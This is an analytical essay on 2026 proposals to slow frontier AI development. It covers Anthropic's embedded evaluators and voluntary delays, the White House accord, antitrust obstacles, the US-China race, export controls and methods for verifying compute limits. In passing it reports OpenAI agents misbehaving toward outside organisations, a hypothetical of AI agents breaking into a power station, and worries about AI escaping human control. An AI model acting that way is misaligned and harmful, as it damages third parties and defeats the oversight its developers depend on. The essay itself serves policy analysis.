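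Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Anthropic began with METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, and let its researchers examine internal data and interview staff. METR reported in early November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, probably in large part because AI itself was helping (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Later that month, Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators had started work.

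The public learned something about Anthropic from METR's report that it could not have found out for itself. OpenAI and Google also learned that a competitor was speeding up. In the race models described earlier, such news makes teams hurry unless they have already agreed to hold back. Anthropic has let evaluators in before reaching any such agreement, so in the short run their work could speed up the race. The evaluators would be far more useful if the companies had agreed on a limit for them to check.

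Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic can write a critical report but can't fine the company or stop a training run. Publicity still puts some pressure on a company, especially one that markets itself as careful. That pressure would be weaker if the company could end the arrangement whenever a report was inconvenient, and no law yet prevents that.

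### Anthropic's five principles and its own first steps

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, partly meets Karpf's objection by asking Congress to give the promises legal force. Parekh sets out its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
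- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed testers could block a model's release, and even its training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing.** Beyond certain levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

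A law like this would do well on all four questions above. Evaluators could see whether a company was obeying, and one that wasn't could lose the right to release its model. The rules would also bind the company's American rivals and any future owner. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who is critical of Anthropic's wider strategy, strongly agrees with him on both points. But American law can't bind Chinese companies, and Congress has not passed the proposal.

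Meanwhile, Anthropic has taken some steps by itself. It will not use a model that advances the frontier for research meant to make future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. It has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to at least January. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. It is pausing general releases until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

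The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the law. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes the gap as a sign of pressure on the company from investors and competitors. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would cover about 15% of the time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would cover between two thirds and nearly all of it. Either wait would slow the company by less than this, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

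The 14-day rule is also hard to check from outside. Anthropic may still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, and safety work can be hard to separate from capabilities work, as reinforcement learning from human feedback showed. An evaluator with access to the company's records might spot a breach, but a rival would have almost no chance.

The delay to the next model is a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" given how close the companies are. A rival three months behind could close almost half the gap in that time, if Anthropic's other research stopped as well. Amodei said that no single incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January. Yet Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have helped, but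 the rise is some evidence against the claim that shareholders would never tolerate a slower pace.

According to Parekh, Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, which means the company can drop them without breaking its word. Unlike the promises in Anthropic's scaling policy, the steps don't depend on what other companies do, so rivals have no direct reason to match them. Amodei is relying on the race to the top to make others follow.

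### OpenAI's own position

OpenAI had published its own proposals a few days before Amodei's September essay. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements, including independent assessment, clear reporting of incidents and shared measures of how close AI was to improving itself. He also supported state laws and wanted international methods for deciding when development should "slow or stop". He said OpenAI would work with other frontier companies with or without the government.

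Altman has stressed that pacing AI development doesn't mean stopping it. He expects progress to remain rapid but thinks it should be slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) require significant resources. He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Taken literally, this rules out the version of "better us than them" that lets a company cut corners because its rival would cut more.

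*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now want similar laws, and that OpenAI again echoed the call for guardrails when Anthropic announced its delay. Amodei credited OpenAI with a new measure of capability, based on how well a model predicts text. A common measure would help both companies, since they can't keep to the same limit if they measure progress differently. But OpenAI did not say how much slower it was willing to go, or for how long, so a rival has no figure to hold it to.

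### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It set no dates at first, but the White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies.

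*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the companies' deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

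The accord improves on earlier promises mainly because several rivals have agreed to complete the same tasks by the same dates. Anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to learn what the auditor found, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and an auditor the company chooses may hesitate to offend it.

None of the accord's deadlines requires a company to slow down, which is probably why Meta and Nvidia could sign even though their chief executives had opposed Amodei's call for a slower pace. The accord makes companies easier to inspect, a useful step toward limiting their pace, but it doesn't change their reasons to race.

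The accord is also voluntary. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and the displeasure of a government that buys AI and controls chip exports. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Companies that would rather avoid a law therefore have another reason to comply, though Anthropic and OpenAI say they want one.

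### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because companies that jointly sell less can charge more. A court might view an agreement to develop AI more slowly in much the same way. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, claiming that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers would have to show that the executives had made an agreement, because executives can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything.

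Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before working on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request "a ruse" and offers its own way to structure safety talks in the meantime. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators.

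Guidance may well be enough for much of what the companies need to discuss. They can warn each other about a dangerous behaviour or compare test methods without mentioning prices or release dates, whereas a broad exemption might protect talk about those too. But guidance only tells companies what the regulators would challenge. Private customers could still sue, as the subscribers did, so a cautious company lawyer might advise against any talk of speed.

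A company can legally delay its own model, and every company can obey a law that slows them all. But two companies that each agree to slow down if the other does risk violating antitrust law. When governments have not acted, that kind of agreement is the most likely to remove the reason to race. Even the clause in OpenAI's charter under which it would agree to stop competing with a rival might violate antitrust law.

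### Whether the proposals serve their authors

Trent calls pacing a "moat" and argues that existential risk has always been Anthropic's marketing. Companies that lead a market often welcome rules that newcomers would struggle to meet. Karpf points out that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf grants that Amodei may be sincere but doubts that he can see where his moral concerns and interests diverge. He observes that Amodei's worry led him to write the essay but not to delay selling shares. The sale raised $81 billion in November.

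Some details of Amodei's proposal don't fit the charge of building a moat well. His rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they wouldn't cover a small newcomer until it caught up. He also opposes letting a federal law block stricter state laws or shield companies that comply with it from lawsuits, and an industry trying to protect itself would normally want both.

A leading company can still benefit from a shared limit on the pace of development, because every company keeps its place. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes his offer easier to believe, since a company has less reason to break an agreement that suits it. But a rival in second or third place might be agreeing to stay there. The leader would probably have to offer it something in return, such as access to safety research or a share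 of the profits, and no company has publicly offered that.

Self-interest also doesn't settle whether pacing would make AI safer, any more than it settled who was right about Soviet missiles. What Karpf's criticism does establish is that the companies should not be the judges of their own promises, and so far they mostly are:

| Promise | Can outsiders see whether the company keeps it? | What would breaking it cost? | Does it depend on rivals? | Does it bind future owners? |
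|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause (2018) | Hardly, since OpenAI judges when it applies | Embarrassment | Yes | Only if the directors insist on it |
| OpenAI's pauses (July to October 2026) | Only from OpenAI's own account | Nothing, since they are over | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, if the evaluators may publish | Criticism and lost trust | No | No |
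| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Only evaluators inside the company can | Little, since it is an experiment | No | No |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model to January 2027 | Only evaluators inside the company can | Criticism | No | No |
| White House accord (September 2026) | In part, such as whether it has hired an auditor | Bad publicity, and perhaps a binding law | No, though six companies share the deadlines | No |

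## The United States and China

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States, because an American law could slow every company that signed the White House accord but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Amodei called this objection "absolutely correct" in his interview with ChinaTalk.

### The case for staying ahead

Aschenbrenner made the fullest case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to improve so quickly once it can do AI research that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). The leader could have AI far above human level while its rivals' AI was still roughly at human level. It could then hack them at will, build billions of drones, and use robot factories to make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, so that even a nuclear arsenal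 would no longer protect the loser.

In Aschenbrenner's plan, the race would end in a deal. Once it was clear that the United States would win, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. He thought China would agree because it would know it had lost.

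Amodei's version of September 2026 is more cautious. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects would pull ahead. The projects might then lose control of their AI, or keep control of it and be able to "militarily dominate democracies".

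Under this rule, the leader should use its lead for safety, but it can gain no more time than the length of that lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed. If American companies halve their pace, China catches up after a year, and the Americans are then six months behind where they would otherwise have been. A gentler slowdown would last longer, but the total delay would still be six months. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research. His rule allows that only if the American lead is that long or China slows down too.

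### Whether China is in the same race

The first premise is that China is able and willing to build superintelligence soon. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, looked for signs that China was racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that he found no support for this in public rhetoric or in the available evidence on investment. They add that governments were spending little on the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download them. Countries in an all-out race would have guarded their models and staff.

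Americans have described AI development as a race much more insistently. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought the day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The advertisement, addressed to the president, read "America Must Win the AI War". Wang's company stood to gain from such a war, which is a reason to check the claim but not to reject it.

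Chinese policy has put more weight on using AI than on being first to AGI. A government plan of August 2025 set targets for adoption, including getting AI devices and agents to more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. Also in 2025, regulators discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of the American chips they were still allowed to have, which would be an odd choice if the government wanted AGI as fast as possible. But some Chinese companies share their American competitors' goal of building AGI. Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's main objective in 2025, and DeepSeek's founder has long said he is trying to build it.

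In 2026, Chinese officials were hostile to slowing down but did not declare a race. The foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). The commerce ministry called his essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Singer thinks this reaction probably reflects current tensions, and that China may change its position if its companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

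A lack of public evidence can't rule out a secret programme, as the Soviet biological weapons effort showed. Even without a national crash programme, Chinese companies will reach dangerous systems soon after the Americans do if they follow a few months behind for ordinary commercial reasons. The first premise is therefore largely true of China's ability. China's intentions are less certain, and they matter more to the third premise, because a government that is not yet racing may still decide to start.

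### The size of the lead

In January 2026, Amodei ranked China second to the United States in AI capabilities and thought it the country most likely to overtake the United States (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The size of the American lead depends on the measure. On benchmarks, it has been small for some time. Abiri notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. These figures come from Stanford's 2025 AI Index and describe models that are now obsolete, but they show how quickly a lead can shrink.

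More recently, Parrack (2026) estimated in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States leads China by only a few months in research but has about nine times as much computing power. Parrack argues that computing power matters more, because companies now use it to run AI systems that do research as well as to run experiments. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, since research speed doesn't increase in proportion to computing power.

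On this view, Amodei's rule is too strict. An American company could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with less than a third of its own computing power and devote the rest to safety, security and customers. The United States could also run far more AI than China even if their models were equally good. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over as China.

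The estimates of research speed, however, compare single companies. If China pooled all its computing power in a single project while five American companies divided theirs equally, each American company would have only 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project. American antitrust law would make it hard for the American companies to pool their computing power in response.

America's lead also depends on how much Chinese companies can copy through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much of China's progress distillation explains. One American official told Reuters, in *China taps US AI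 models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has a motive for its account, since the official's supports tighter restrictions and the developers want credit for their own work.

Distillation makes the American lead harder to keep, but it also makes slowing down safer. *America First*, a Substack essay, suggests that if open models elsewhere depend on American ones, slowing the American companies would slow those models' progress too, though its author calls this speculation. Suppose that half of China's progress came from copying. If American companies halved their pace, China would fall to three quarters of its former speed. A six-month American lead would last two years, rather than the one year it would last if China kept its full speed.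 American companies could therefore delay their progress by a year, rather than six months, before China caught up. A country that only copied could never overtake. So the more of China's progress Washington attributes to distillation, the weaker its case that China would race ahead if American companies slowed down.

Stolen models are a greater threat, because a rival that copies a finished model gains all of its capability at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a common view that AI companies have reached only the second or third of five security levels, where the fifth means withstanding the most determined state spies. Parrack therefore sees time to improve security as another benefit of pacing.

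### Whether a lead would be decisive

The AI race may have no single leader. Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model while the other had more robots, factories or engineers, and that a country still has to build AI-driven drones and keep them supplied. China is strong in manufacturing, so a few months' lead in software might not give the United States military control over China.

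Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. Someone with AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. Each step ahead may also take more resources than the last, while a follower can learn from the leader's work or steal it. Gaining control over others therefore requires a much larger lead than coming first does.

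Aschenbrenner replies that a small lead grows when progress accelerates. If AI research became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would contain as much progress as two and a half years did before. Amodei reports that AI has already begun to speed up its own development, so this reply is stronger than it was in 2024. The acceleration could turn a commercial lead into a military one before the follower caught up.

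But the same acceleration makes AI harder to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very rapid progress leaves less time to notice and correct faults, and that a country can't dominate others with AI it doesn't control. The second premise is therefore most plausible when progress is very rapid, which is also when winning is most dangerous for the winner.

Experts also disagree about whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. It might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence nearly perfect. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Nobody can test this in advance, and even if Fearon is right, a government might act on the fear that deterrence will fail.

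### How a race could start a war

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of racing: losing to the rival, starting a war and losing control of AI. If the United States sped up the race and then lost, it might face a China that was both ahead and hostile.

A war could begin in several ways. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that feels it is falling behind may let AI make more of its military decisions. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A government that expected to lose its deterrent might also attack before that happened.

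They think a deliberate attack on a rival's data centres is fairly unlikely at present, because leaders may not take superintelligence seriously and both countries have nuclear weapons. That could change if one side saw the other's AI improving very rapidly. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so fear of a rival's AI progress could add to the existing dispute in a crisis there. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

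This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. China would have the most reason to strike when an American victory became clear, which is also when he wanted to offer the deal. He meant the offer to prevent a last attempt at sabotage, but a promise to share is hardest to believe once the winner no longer needs the loser's agreement.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object that other catastrophes would still be possible if the alignment problem were solved, including war, misuse by whoever controlled the AI, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Governments need time to pass laws and negotiate treaties, as well as time for technical research. If development is twice as fast, everyone has half as long to prepare for each new level of capability.

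All this counts against the fourth premise, that joining the race raises the chance of a good outcome more than the added haste raises the chance of a bad one. It counts less against Amodei's rule than against an all-out race, because he would use the lead to slow down. But a government that is always trying to keep its lead will usually find a reason to put off slowing down.

### The fear of authoritarian dominance

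The best reply to the critics is that a Chinese victory could be terrible even if nobody lost control of the AI. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Amodei wrote in the essay that Axios quotes. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police officers and informers, who can refuse an order or change sides. AI that watched everyone and drones that always obeyed would remove this check, and a government that had them might never fall. Even a small chance of such a future can justify some risk of accidents.

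The danger of a lasting dictatorship is a good reason not to let China gain an overwhelming advantage, but it doesn't show that the United States needs one. Americans would be just as safe from Chinese rule if neither country could dominate the other, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation and deterrence could achieve such a balance with less risk.

The fifth premise also requires American companies to be more careful than Chinese ones. Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". The Future of Life Institute's grades give this some support, since the Chinese companies scored well below OpenAI and Anthropic. Events in 2026 count against the premise. According to Parrack, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Bauschard sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape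 human control but treating it, when discussing China, as a weapon that will do whatever its owner wants.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a loss of control over AI or an AI-designed disease would not stop at the borders of Amodei's proposed alliance. If Chinese companies really are careless, a lead over them would not protect Americans from their accidents, but sharing safety methods with them might.

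### What export controls do

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It has since tightened and loosened the rules several times. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the policy to a change in American officials' thinking in 2021 and 2022, when a general worry about AI misuse became a worry about China, and the wish to reach AGI first led to a plan to slow China down.

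Export controls can make it safer for the United States to slow down. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. If controls add three months to the lead, Amodei's rule allows three more months of delay. Parrack's case for pacing depends on controls even more, because it rests on an advantage in computing power that large chip sales or smuggling could erode.

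Chinese officials can see the same controls as an attempt to keep their country weak. Amodei's September essay called for limits on chips, computing power and models, as well as eventual cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, called the proposal hostile because it openly sought to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. This is another example of the security dilemma, complicated by the fact that the people recommending the controls also sell the models that the controls protect.

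Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which is slow and expensive at first. If China eventually built a successful chip industry, the US government would lose much of its influence and know less about how many chips China has.

The controls give China a reason to slow down only if doing so could get them lifted. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Such a threat works only if the United States would really refrain from carrying it out once China agreed.

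That is difficult, because every chip sold to China reduces the advantage that makes an American slowdown safe. One compromise would be to sell chips only for data centres that inspectors could visit. If the inspections worked, China would gain computing power without being able to use it secretly.

In his latest remarks, Amodei still favours pressure over a treaty. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he thinks a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubts it would last. He prefers a mix of national rules, chip controls and limits on distillation.

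### What the governments have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk about AI. Before their September dialogue, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to define urgent safety concerns and share research. After a summit that month, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

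Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

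An unwritten promise about military decisions does little to reassure military leaders, because each government can later describe it differently and neither has said how it would check the other's weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi made an earlier, clearer promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they didn't provide for inspections either.

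The incident channel may prove more useful than it sounds. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power station, Chinese officials would need to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. Both governments benefit from an honest answer even if they keep racing, so the channel requires little trust. But nothing they have announced limits how fast either may develop AI, so the channel hardly affects the third premise.

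### Which limits the two countries could check

The two sides have to say what they are slowing before anyone can verify a slowdown. Leicht lists several possibilities, including a model's capabilities, the computing power a company uses and how it divides its resources between new models and existing ones. Singer warns that "the science of verification is nascent". Still, some methods are much closer to use than others.

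The size of a data centre is AI's closest equivalent to a test explosion, because outsiders can observe it. Satellite images can show the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, and the power supply limits how many chips can run inside. If each chip and its cooling need 1.5 kilowatts, a 100-megawatt site can run at most about 67,000 chips. But two identical buildings could be used for different work, one to train a new model and the other to answer customers' questions.

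Counting chips gives a better estimate of what AI models a country could train. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare factory records with the serial numbers they found in data centres. A chip's response time could also help verify its location. A signal travels no more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a computer at a known location signals a chip and receives a reply within four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres. Smuggled chips and undeclared factories would remain a problem, and a government might tamper with the chips it owned.

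Inspectors would have to examine training to learn what the chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training. A developer would hand over a record of the whole training run, and inspectors could repeat short parts of it to see whether the snapshots matched. They could check just a sample of the chips. If 1% of the declared chips were working on a forbidden model, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But the sample can't include undeclared chips, so this method relies on an accurate count.

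| What inspectors would check | What they could miss | How ready the method is |
|---|---|---|
| Size and power use of data centres | What the chips are doing, and small or hidden sites | Usable now for large sites |
| Number and location of chips | Smuggled chips and secret factories | The counting is simple, but it needs access; location checks need testing against a hostile state |
| Records of training runs | Runs on undeclared chips | Research stage |
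| Work inside the companies | Work in secret laboratories | Evaluators have started at Anthropic, but no rival state has inspectors there |
| Better algorithms | Most of the work, which needs only people and ordinary computers | No good method |

Inspection could also expose secrets. Detailed training records could teach a rival how to build a better model, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. For Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a central research problem is how to confirm that a country is keeping its promise while revealing as little else as possible. AI might eventually help, for example by examining records and reporting only whether they show a violation, but both sides would have to trust the AI.

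Even a good limit would weaken over time. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and better algorithms halve that number every year. After three years, 12,500 chips would be enough, and a much smaller building could hold them. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually ordinary business computers would exceed it.

The amount of warning inspectors could give depends on the kind of cheating. A new data centre takes a year or more to build, so satellites could reveal it well before it trained anything. A company that already had the chips could switch them within a few days from serving customers to training. With an American lead of only a few months, a limit on construction would do little to reassure Washington unless inspectors could also see what existing data centres were doing. China, being behind, would want even faster warning.

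An agreement would need penalties for cheating as well as ways to detect it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point but admit that few detailed proposals exist. They also examine a 2025 plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which each country would sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. Fear of sabotage might deter countries for a time. But a government that wrongly believed its rival was hiding a training run might bomb a harmless data centre, so enforcement by sabotage would need better verification than anyone has yet.
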